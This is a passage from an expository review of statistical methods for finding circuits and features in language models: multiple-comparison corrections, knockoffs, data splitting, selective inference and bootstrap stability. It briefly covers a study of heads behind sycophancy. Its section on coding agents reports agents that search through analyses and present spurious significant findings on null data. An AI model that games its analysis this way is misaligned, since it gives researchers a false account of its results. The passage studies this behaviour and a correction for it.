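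The heads had the same roles on 500 further prompts for each combination. Removing the writers lowered support for the right answer in all six cases, and removing the cancellers raised it and increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Because these prompts weren't used to choose the heads, this evidence doesn't depend on the earlier corrections.

It is less certain that individual heads meet the minimum effect of 5%. Head 12.0 in Pythia-410M has an estimated effect of −5.4% on one task, with a 95% interval from −7.4% to −3.5%. The effect almost certainly differs from zero, but its true size could easily be below 5%. The correction applied only to the test of whether the effect differs from zero.

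### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often study learned features instead of neurons or heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, most of which are zero on any given input. A single layer can have tens of thousands of these features, and their activations are often correlated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to select features without calculating a p-value for each one.

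A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same statistical relationship to the other features as the original, but researchers generate it without using the labels they want to predict. If the original predicts the labels much better than its copy, the original probably carries information about them.

Let X be the table of real features and X̃ the table of their knockoffs. The central requirement is the swap condition:

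(X, X̃) with the columns in S swapped has the same distribution as (X, X̃), for every set S of features.

Swapping any features with their knockoffs should leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The knockoffs must also add no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain.

Enkhbayar applied the method to the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. The layer's autoencoder has 32,768 features. Estimating the correlations among all of them would have required far more sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This selection did not use the labels, so it did not favour features that happened to match them.

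The next step was to fit a logistic regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of its inputs, to the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. A penalty on large weights pushed many of them towards zero. The statistic for feature j compares the sizes of two weights:

W = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance. The knockoff+ threshold is the smallest positive t, among the observed sizes of W, for which

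(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The procedure selects every feature with W at or above this threshold. With q set at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 0.1.

The added 1 in the numerator makes the knockoff+ guarantee valid for finite samples, but it also means that when q is 0.1, the procedure selects either no features or at least ten. If only five heads mattered for a task, any selection it made would include at least five others. Knockoff+ is therefore better suited to large sets of features than to the short lists of heads in many circuits.

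### How far the knockoff result can be trusted

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment, with at most 10% false discoveries, and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Each part of this conclusion needs qualifying.

The 10% limit depends on the swap condition, which the knockoffs probably do not meet. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) model with the same averages and covariances as the real features. But the feature with the third-highest W was zero on all but 5.2% of inputs, while a value drawn from a Gaussian distribution is almost never exactly zero. Swapping such a feature with its knockoff therefore changes the distribution of the data. W may then be more likely to take one sign than the other even for an irrelevant feature, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%.

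A simulation could measure the actual rate by generating artificial labels from a known set of features, running the procedure, and counting how many selected features were outside the set. Enkhbayar does not report such a test. The study also used a single random draw of the knockoffs, and another draw would probably change some selections near the threshold.

Enkhbayar presents the gap between selected and rejected features as further support. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones, above the ratio of 2 to 3 that Enkhbayar calls meaningful. But sorting features by W and splitting them at a threshold creates part of this gap by itself. Pure Gaussian noise split at the same point would give a ratio of about 2, so the benchmark of 2 to 3 is too low to be informative. The reported ratio is well above 2, so there probably is real signal.

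The result also shows only an association, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The labels came from people, not from the model's own output, and the study did not intervene on any feature. A feature that responds to the word "dull" could help to predict a negative review even if later layers did not use it. To test whether the model uses the feature, a researcher would have to ablate it and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns. The knockoff method does not support this description, because it treats negative values as chance results for irrelevant features.

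The claim about noise is the weakest. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is small or because another feature carries the same information. When two features carry the same information, the regression may give most of the weight to one, or split it so that neither passes, even though each would predict well alone.

At least 150 of the 512 features Enkhbayar tested, or about 30%, appear to carry some signal. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If irrelevant features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, there can be at most about 360 of them (twice 180), which leaves about 150 that carry signal. This minimum is rough, and it relies on the same symmetry that the Gaussian model puts in doubt. The estimate does not apply to the autoencoder as a whole, because the study tested only the most active 1.6% of its features.

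### Errors that a correction does not cover

A correction applies only to the tests the researcher counts. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads involved both in judging whether a statement is true and in sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Pandey ranked each model's heads separately on the two tasks, took the top √N from each list, where N is the model's total number of heads, and kept the heads that were on both. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of them were in the top 15 for both tasks.

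Pandey then tested the shared heads as a group, with three kinds of intervention on each of six models. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for these 18 tests, 14 remained significant. The correction did not change any outcomes, because the other four had corrected p-values of 0.42 or higher and would have failed without it too.

Pandey did not correct for searching through 208 to 5,120 heads per model, but did test the overlap between the two lists, which by chance would have been about one head. Pandey also ran a stricter test on eight models, shuffling heads only within their own layers, and in all eight the overlap was far larger than chance (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that the two tasks rely on many of the same heads. It doesn't establish that each of the 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B belongs in the group, because none of them had an individual significance test corrected for the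 search.

A head that passes a corrected test by a wide margin may still not do what the researcher thought. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. One test compared a head's attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence with its attention from a new word to a random earlier position. For head 3.0, the first was 51 times the second, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The Bonferroni cutoff for 144 heads was 0.00035.

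Balogh also measured how often the head responded to words that had not appeared before. These false alarms became more common as the number of distinct words in the text increased, closely following the formula for a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking set membership. But the texts with more distinct words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, head 3.0 gave a false alarm for every new word, even when the earlier text had only five distinct words. Ordinary heads chosen for comparison did the same.

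Balogh concluded that the head attends to earlier text in general and removed it from the list. The difference in the original test was not due to chance, so no correction for the number of heads tested could have exposed the mistake. Three other heads with similarly small p-values passed the new control.

Researchers can also correct for the number of components without correcting for the different ways they could have defined a success. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, studied 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun trained a small interface that let the model handle tasks such as copying strings of bits, and four heads were among the most damaging to ablate in this setup. All four also ranked in the top 38 for attending to matching words in English sentences. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen with probability 0.0013.

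Bektursun had also measured other kinds of attention and could have used a different cutoff. To account for these choices, Bektursun shuffled the attention scores 10,000 times and counted how often the four heads reached the top 30, 38 or 50 on any of three attention measures. The p-value rose tenfold to 0.0133, which is still below 0.05.

This calculation started from the four heads that fitted the pattern, but the two most damaging heads on each task gave five distinct heads, and the fifth ranked 114th for matching words. Bektursun reports a probability of 0.006 that at least four of the five reach the top 38, but this figure does not account for the other measures and cutoffs. The probability that at least four reach the top 50 is about 0.017 on a single measure and could be as high as 0.05 with three.

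Both calculations also treat heads in different layers as interchangeable, even though three of the four heads are in layer 27. If that layer tends to score highly on both rankings, some of the agreement could come from the layer rather than the individual heads. Shuffling within layers, as Pandey did, would test this. Bektursun's results give some reason for concern. On a separate robotics task, ablating the layer 26 heads with higher word-matching scores tended to do less damage, the opposite of the pattern across all six layers.

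## The case for separating selection from testing

Correcting for the number of components tested limits how many false ones pass, but it does not fix the overestimated effect sizes of those that do. A head usually passes a threshold partly because its effect is real and partly because the particular prompts used happened to raise its score. Its score is therefore too high on average, even when the head belongs on the list, and any later measurement on the same prompts includes the same chance error. Statisticians call this reuse of data double dipping. The remedy is to measure or test each component with information not used to select it.

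### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to a task and then study those more closely. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) tested this practice on data known to contain no effect.

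Researchers started with real brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then divided the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

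A strict selection threshold does not prevent this. The researchers also simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a correction that held the familywise error rate at 5%. They then used the same data to test whether the region was more active in A than in B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels at the region's edge whose readings in condition A were high by chance.

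Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind. The distortion could be small or affect only a minor result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

Reusing the selection data for testing is harmless when the quantity tested is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. For example, a researcher who studies every head in layer 5 because of the layer's position can test them on any prompts. Independence is harder to judge when a researcher selects heads by their total effect on two tasks, A + B, and then tests the difference, A − B, on the same prompts. If the errors in A and B are independent, the covariance between the sum and the difference is Var(A) − Var(B), which is zero only if both estimates are equally precise. With fewer prompts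 for task B, the selection would favour heads whose effect on B was overestimated, and the estimated difference would be too low.

### How much selection inflates an effect

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on a task, and that each head's measured effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat. With 100 prompts, each head's average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1 nats. A head chosen in advance would score zero on average, but the largest of 144 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. The top head would therefore seem to have an effect of about 0.26 nats, as if ablating it cut the probability of the right word by almost a quarter. The top five heads would average about 0.22 nats on the prompts used to select them, but zero on average on new prompts.

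Using more prompts makes the exaggeration smaller in nats but does not make the test valid. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.03 nats and the top head's apparent effect falls to 0.08 nats, which is still 2.6 standard errors above zero. A researcher who tested the top head as if it had been chosen in advance would typically get a p-value of about 0.004 with either number of prompts.

The inflation is much smaller for heads with large effects. Let μ be a head's true effect and c the cutoff, both in standard errors. Among the occasions when the head passes, its average score is

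μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The table uses a cutoff of 2.

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average score when it passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 | 0.06 |

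A head whose true effect is exactly at the cutoff passes only in the half of draws where noise raises its score, so its average passing score overstates the effect by 40%. A head with twice that effect passes almost every time, and its average passing score is only about 1% too high. The average scores in the first three rows are close together, at 2.4 to 2.8, so a score in that range is weak evidence of whether the true effect is zero or two.

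Simulations in *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) show the same pattern in confidence intervals. Each simulation picked the largest of several estimates and gave it an ordinary 90% interval. The interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time when the signal was strong, 77.9% when it was medium, and 0.85% when there was no signal.

### Splitting the prompts

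The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. For example, Huang measured an average of 0.412 nats for five GPT-2 heads on held-out prompts, so selection did not inflate that figure. Ordinary tests and intervals are valid on the second set however the researcher used the first, even if they chose components by looking at plots and following hunches.

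The held-out set is no longer an independent test once it influences the selection. A researcher who gets a disappointing result, changes the cutoff and tests again on the same held-out prompts is double dipping.

Splitting also reduces statistical power, because each stage uses only part of the data. Suppose one head has a true effect of 0.3 nats, the other 143 have none, and the standard deviation is again 1 nat. Testing all 144 heads on 200 prompts with a Bonferroni correction would detect the head about 75% of the time. Selecting the top ten heads on 100 of those prompts and testing them on the other 100 would detect it only about 54% of the time, even though the correction would cover ten tests instead of 144. With 200 prompts for each stage, the detection rate would rise to about 92%.

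Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend first considering whether to test everything, with a correction for multiple comparisons, instead of selecting. This works well for finding which heads have an effect, but the scores of the heads that pass are still inflated. Estimating their effect sizes without bias requires separate data or one of the adjustments described below.

Cross-validation recovers some of the lost data. The researcher divides the prompts into several parts, selects components on all but one, measures them on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The selection has to start afresh each time, so the selected heads may differ between rounds. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence over a series of letters, selected attention heads this way. It divided the data by blocks of conversation, so no trial contributed to both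 the selection and the measurement of a head.

Keeping whole blocks together matters because observations in the same block tend to share random errors. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore advise splitting fMRI data by scanning run rather than by individual reading. For circuits, the equivalent of a run is a template, the fixed sentence pattern that a researcher fills with different names or objects.

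Suppose that each of 144 heads has an effect that averages zero over all templates but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, in addition to the variation of 1 nat between prompts. A researcher writes ten templates and selects the top head on 500 prompts made from them. The variance of each head's average is 0.3²/10 + 1²/500 = 0.009 + 0.002 = 0.011, so the standard error is about 0.105 and the top head would appear to have an effect of about 0.28 nats. Templates account for nine elevenths of the variance, so about 0.23 nats of this false effect will reappear if the researcher tests the head on 500 new prompts from the same ten templates, but the effect would average zero on new templates.

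In *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which they selected features on every other observation and tested them on the rest. The test had the correct 5% error rate when the observations were independent, but the rate rose above 5% when neighbouring observations were correlated, which made the two halves correlated too.

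A researcher can split by both template and prompt, using some templates only for selection and others only for testing, with different names and objects in each. The number of templates then matters more than the number of prompts. In the example above, increasing the prompts from 500 to 5,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.105 to 0.096.

### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional selective inference uses all the data for both selection and testing, but adjusts the test for the fact that the component was selected. Suppose a researcher tests only the heads that score more than 2 standard errors above zero. The conditional p-value is the probability that a head with no effect would score at least as high as the observed value, z, given that it passed the cutoff:

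p = P(Z ≥ z) / P(Z > 2),

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The denominator is 0.0228. For a head that scores 2.5, the ordinary p-value is 0.0062 and the conditional one is 0.0062/0.0228, or about 0.27. More than a quarter of inert heads that pass the cutoff would score at least this high, so the score is weak evidence. For a head that scores 4, the conditional p-value is 0.000032/0.0228, or about 0.0014. A head needs a score of about 3.05 to reach a conditional p-value of 0.05.

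The same reasoning gives confidence intervals, which can be very wide. For the head that scores 2.5, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 standard errors, and the conditional one from −5.0 to 4.3. The conditional interval extends so low because a head with a strongly negative effect would almost never pass the cutoff, but if it did, it would score only just above it. For the head that scores 4, the conditional interval is 1.6 to 6.0, not much wider than the ordinary 2.0 to 6.0. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average, because those for scores near the cutoff can be so extreme.

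A top-k rule has no fixed cutoff, but if the scores are independent, the highest score that missed the list can serve as one. For a researcher who keeps the top five heads, the cutoff is the sixth head's score. Suppose the sixth head scores 3.0 and the fifth 3.1. The fifth head's ordinary p-value is 0.001, but its conditional p-value is P(Z ≥ 3.1)/P(Z > 3.0), or about 0.72. If the top head scores 8, its conditional p-value is below 10⁻¹². The method therefore gives almost no support to a head that scores just above the cutoff, but barely weakens the evidence for one that scores far above it.

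Heads run on the same prompts usually have correlated scores, which require a more general calculation. Katsuoka and colleagues describe one for normally distributed data with known variances and correlations.

1. Separate the data into the estimate being tested and a remainder that is independent of it.
2. Hold the remainder fixed and let the estimate take every possible value. This produces a line of hypothetical datasets that includes the real one.
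3. Run the selection algorithm along the line and mark the stretches where it makes the same selection as it did on the real data.
4. Calculate the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those stretches.

Previously, a statistician had to work out the third step by hand for each algorithm. Katsuoka and colleagues' software, AutoSI, does it automatically by recording every comparison the algorithm makes and solving for the point where the result of that comparison would change. The algorithm must be deterministic, must always finish, and must use only basic arithmetic and comparisons, including sorting. One of their examples is a top-k rule that selects the three features most correlated with an outcome.

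Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten the intervals by making the selection slightly random. Instead of always taking the k highest scores, their method gives every possible list E of k candidates a probability proportional to

exp(s(E) / (τσ)),

where s(E) is the list's total score, σ is the spread of the totals over all possible lists, and τ sets the amount of randomness. When τ is small, the method nearly always picks the true top k. Because the researcher set these probabilities, the adjustment for selection follows directly from the formula, without a search for the stretches where the selection stays the same. A selected head is also no longer certain to have beaten a sharp cutoff, so a narrow win does not make its interval so wide.

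The researcher chooses q, the largest acceptable average shortfall in the total score, in units of σ, and sets τ to q divided by the natural logarithm of the number of possible lists. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 20, so a q of 0.5 gives a τ of 0.025. In one of Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, the older conditional intervals were 496% longer than theirs. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs, but selected noticeably worse candidates because it used only half the sample.

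### Dividing the information in each score

Data thinning divides each score into two independent parts by adding random noise, so it works even when there are no separate prompts to set aside. Suppose a score Y has a normal distribution with a known standard error σ. The researcher chooses a share ε of the information to use for selection, draws a random number ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and calculates

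Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = Y − Y₁.

The two parts are independent, so the researcher can select heads with Y₁ and test them with Y₂. For a head with a score of 0.25 nats, a standard error of 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise drawn is 0.03, then Y₁ is 0.155 and Y₂ is 0.095. Doubling them to restore the original scale gives 0.31 for selection and 0.19 for testing, each with a standard error of 0.14, the same as from splitting the prompts in half.

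A reader with only a paper's table of average scores and standard errors could use this method without the original prompts. But the two parts are independent only if the standard error is right. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, their correlation is one third, and some of the chance error that affected the selection also affects the test. When the heads' scores are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations.

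Thinning also works only for certain distributions. It cannot divide a single yes-or-no result, such as whether ablating a head changed the model's answer on one prompt, although an average over many prompts may be close enough to normal to thin. Data fission covers more cases by allowing the two parts to be dependent. The researcher then tests with the distribution of the second part given the first, which is often hard to work out. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) extends thinning to regressions that set many weights to zero, including the one Enkhbayar used to select sentiment features.

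*Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (Dharamshi, Zou and Witten, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of the assumptions about distributions. The researcher adds random noise W to each observation X to get X + W, subtracts the same noise to get X − W, and chooses a hypothesis by looking only at the sums. The researcher then estimates the average difference expected for each sum under the null hypothesis, and subtracts this estimate from the actual difference. If the null hypothesis is true, what remains should be unrelated to the sums, so any relationship is evidence against it. The method works for almost any continuous or count data with a finite variance, and the researcher need not describe how the selection was made. Its power depends on the amount of noise and on which relationship the researcher tests for.

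### Intervals that hold for any selection rule

A researcher can also make the intervals wide enough to cover every candidate at once. If there is a 95% probability that all 144 intervals contain their true values, then the interval for whichever head the researcher later selects has at least a 95% probability of containing its true value. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.6 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.0, or 4.8 for 32,491 edges. These intervals are always finite, and they remain valid even if the selection was informal or unrecorded.

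The guarantee for Bonferroni intervals is an average over all the selections that a study might have made. Neufeld and colleagues show why this can mislead, using a simulation in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni intervals set at 90% contained the selected candidate's true effect in 98.3% of datasets overall, but in only 81.1% of the datasets where a candidate with no effect was wrongly selected. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer methods whose guarantee holds for the candidate actually selected, though they acknowledge that these methods can have almost no power.

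Simultaneous intervals are also harder to construct when a component's effect depends on which others the researcher selects, because there is then a separate quantity for every possible set. For just 20 features, Katsuoka and colleagues had to correct for all 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million.

Some evidence suggests that strict separation isn't always necessary. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compared ways of estimating treatment effects in subgroups selected from the data. Methods that reused the data without shrinking the estimated effects towards zero did poorly, as expected. Bayesian methods that did shrink them generally gave the narrowest intervals among the methods that reused data. Methods that kept a separate sample for the estimates had less data to work with.

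For attention heads, this approach requires an assumption about how effects vary across the model. If true effects followed a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the scores, the best estimate of each effect would be half its score. But often a few heads have very large effects and many have effects near zero, so halving every score would badly underestimate the largest effects.

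### Which methods suit circuits

For most circuit studies, splitting the data between selection and testing is enough. Researchers build tasks such as IOI from templates, so they can generate thousands of new prompts, and the only extra work is running the model on them. They can then give each stage as much data as the whole study would otherwise have used, which avoids most of the loss in statistical power. Writing new templates takes more work, but the more elaborate methods also need them, because neither a truncated normal distribution nor added noise can show how a head behaves on a template missing from the data.

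Conditional methods and thinning are more useful when prompts are scarce, for instance when they come from a few real transcripts of a rare failure or when an expert must label each one. No published study appears to have applied conditional selective inference, data thinning or data fission to circuit discovery. The closest applications that Katsuoka and colleagues mention are to the outputs of deep neural networks, not to the choice of internal components.

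The methods would fit some selection rules better than others. A rule that scores every component once and then applies a cutoff, such as Xu's attention cutoffs, is simple to condition on. So is a rule that selects the edges with the highest EAP scores, if the researcher fixed the number of edges in advance. If the researcher instead chose the number after seeing how faithful each circuit was, the calculation would have to include that choice.

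Other rules have several stages. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) patches the 50 heads that rank highest in a first screening. It keeps only those whose ablation hurts the target task more than it hurts three comparison conditions, then selects the top 20 by a combined score. Each stage only sorts or compares scores, so a researcher could in principle condition on all of them. The paper also runs a greedy search as a check. Each step keeps the earlier heads ablated and adds the head that does the most further damage. The search stops after ten heads or when the further damage falls below 5% of the first head's effect.

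A greedy search is harder to condition on because each measurement depends on the earlier choices. Katsuoka and colleagues' method requires knowing what the algorithm would have selected on slightly different data. With different scores, the search might have started with another head, and the next step would then need the effects of pairs that nobody has ablated. The hypothetical datasets don't include these effects or any prompts on which to measure them, only scores. ACDC's pruning has the same problem with thousands of edges.

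One way around this is to condition on every decision the algorithm made, not just on its final selection. The test is still valid but loses most of its power. Katsuoka and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven real datasets, using a regression tuned by cross-validation. Results were significant in 30% to 84% of trials, depending on the dataset, when the test conditioned only on the final selection, and in 2% to 8% when it conditioned on every decision.

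One search in particle physics scanned 5,036 distributions for unexpected peaks. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes how physicists repeat the whole of such a search on many simulated datasets with no signal, to see how often chance alone would produce a peak as striking as the best one in the real data. The method works for any procedure, however many steps it has, but requires realistic data in which the null hypothesis is true. Wessel produced such data for patching scores by reversing their signs at random. It is less clear how to produce it for a pruning algorithm that compares each reduced graph with the full model. For these algorithms, testing the finished circuit on new prompts and templates is much easier than reconstructing its selection.

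### When a coding agent chose the analysis

Some selection rules cannot be written down. AI coding agents, language models that can read files and write and run code, now carry out whole analyses for researchers. An agent might try dozens of approaches before settling on one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how much this distorts results. They gave agents simulated data on an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

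Their correction relies on the fact that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again.

1. Let the agent choose an analysis and report its p-value, u.
2. Draw random subsets of the data, without replacement, and run the agent's finished code on each.
3. Sort the subsets into those where this analysis gives a p-value of u or less (the "tail") and those where it gives a larger one (the "body").
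4. Give fresh copies of the agent the original instructions and one subset each, and record how often they choose the same analysis in each group.

If a₁ is the share of tail runs that choose the same analysis and a₀ is the share of body runs, the corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays the same. The more it favours the analysis when the result looks good, the larger the corrected p-value becomes.

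In one application, GPT-6-Luna examined survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It tried the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 15.8% of 500 tail runs and 6.4% of 500 body runs. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the result remained significant. On the simulated data with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance.

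Agents sometimes correct their own p-values for the number of analyses they tried, but Gunsilius and colleagues found these corrections unreliable. In a study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. On subsets of the same data, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194. An agent also can't count the analyses it would have run if the data had looked different.

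The replay method assumes that the instructions don't depend on the data, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that its tendency to favour good results is similar on the smaller subsets. The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough to measure, which could be hard in circuit discovery, where it might choose among many combinations of heads, metrics and cutoffs. The method also needs many runs of the agent, with 640 for each result in the main simulation.

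An agent that studies circuits can usually get new prompts, so a simpler check is possible. The researcher runs the agent's finished code, unchanged, on data the agent has never seen. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with the analyses GPT-6-Luna had chosen for the employment programme. On new datasets with no effect, the code gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

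## The case that a discovered circuit is an unstable estimate

Testing selected components on separate data can show that they have real effects, but a second batch of prompts might still give a different circuit whose effects are just as real. Méloux and colleagues therefore argue that a circuit, like any statistical estimate, needs a measure of its uncertainty. They examined how much circuits vary when found with EAP-IG, the scoring method that averages gradients along a line between two inputs.

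### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the sample without requiring new data. For a circuit, it works as follows.

1. From the original n pairs of prompts, draw n pairs at random with replacement. Some pairs appear several times and others not at all, so a resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original pairs on average.
2. Score every edge on the resampled dataset and select a circuit with the usual rule.
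3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and average the results.

Méloux and colleagues used 100 resampled datasets to study GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a model from Meta with about ten times as many parameters) and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject–verb agreement, the prompt is "The worker" or "The workers", and the model should continue with the matching verb form. In Greater-Than, the prompt is "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", and the model should continue with a number above 42.

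They also compared circuits from newly generated datasets and, for IOI and Greater-Than, circuits from paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for resampled datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with these scores would share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges, respectively. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit.

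The table gives results for each task-model pair except GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, which the published averages leave out. The number of edges comes from one run on a fixed dataset. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

| Task and model | Edges | Jaccard, resampled | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrased | Error, resampled | Error, new datasets |
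|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
| IOI, Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Agreement, Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
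| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |

Only one of the eight combinations reached 0.8 with resampled data. Méloux and colleagues trace this instability to the scores of individual edges. They measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for one pair of prompts at a time, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that the signal for any one edge is weak compared with the noise, so it is hard to find a stable circuit from a limited sample.

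### Spread across prompts and error in the average

The spread of edge scores across prompts doesn't by itself show that a circuit is unstable, because researchers select edges by their average scores over many prompts. If an edge's standard deviation is half its mean, the standard error of its average over 1,000 independent prompts is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as it roughly does for many EAP scores, the standard error is 3.2%, which still puts the average about 32 standard errors from zero. With 50 prompts, the two standard errors would be 7% and 14%.

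The errors could be larger for edges near the cutoff, which matter most to the selection. An edge with an average effect near zero can have a standard deviation many times its mean, and a lenient cutoff may fall among such edges. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from a few templates.

Some of the spread may reflect real differences between templates rather than noise. Suppose an edge always has an effect of 2 in one template and 0 in another, and a dataset contains equal numbers of prompts from each. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, even though the effect doesn't vary within either template. More prompts would give a more precise average, but it still wouldn't describe the edge's effect in either template.

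### How a cutoff magnifies small errors

Even a standard error of 1.6% can change a circuit if many edges have nearly equal scores. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 100 edges, and each edge near the cutoff has a true score 0.1% lower than the one above it. The standard error is then 16 times the gap between neighbouring scores. If the edges' errors are independent, the lists from two datasets of 1,000 prompts would share about 91 edges, giving a Jaccard index of 91/109, or 0.83. With a standard error of 3.2%, they would share about 82, and the index would fall to about 0.70. But if neighbouring scores were 1% apart, a standard error of 1.6% would change only about one edge.

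In this example, nearly all the edges that change have true scores within a few per cent of the cutoff. The two circuits would therefore have almost the same total importance, even though their Jaccard index might fall below 0.8. Losing an edge at the cutoff lowers the index as much as losing the most important edge in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the edges by importance might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

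The size of the circuit also affects how strict a minimum of 0.8 is. If two circuits have k edges each, and each contains d edges that the other lacks, their Jaccard index is

J = (k − d) / (k + d).

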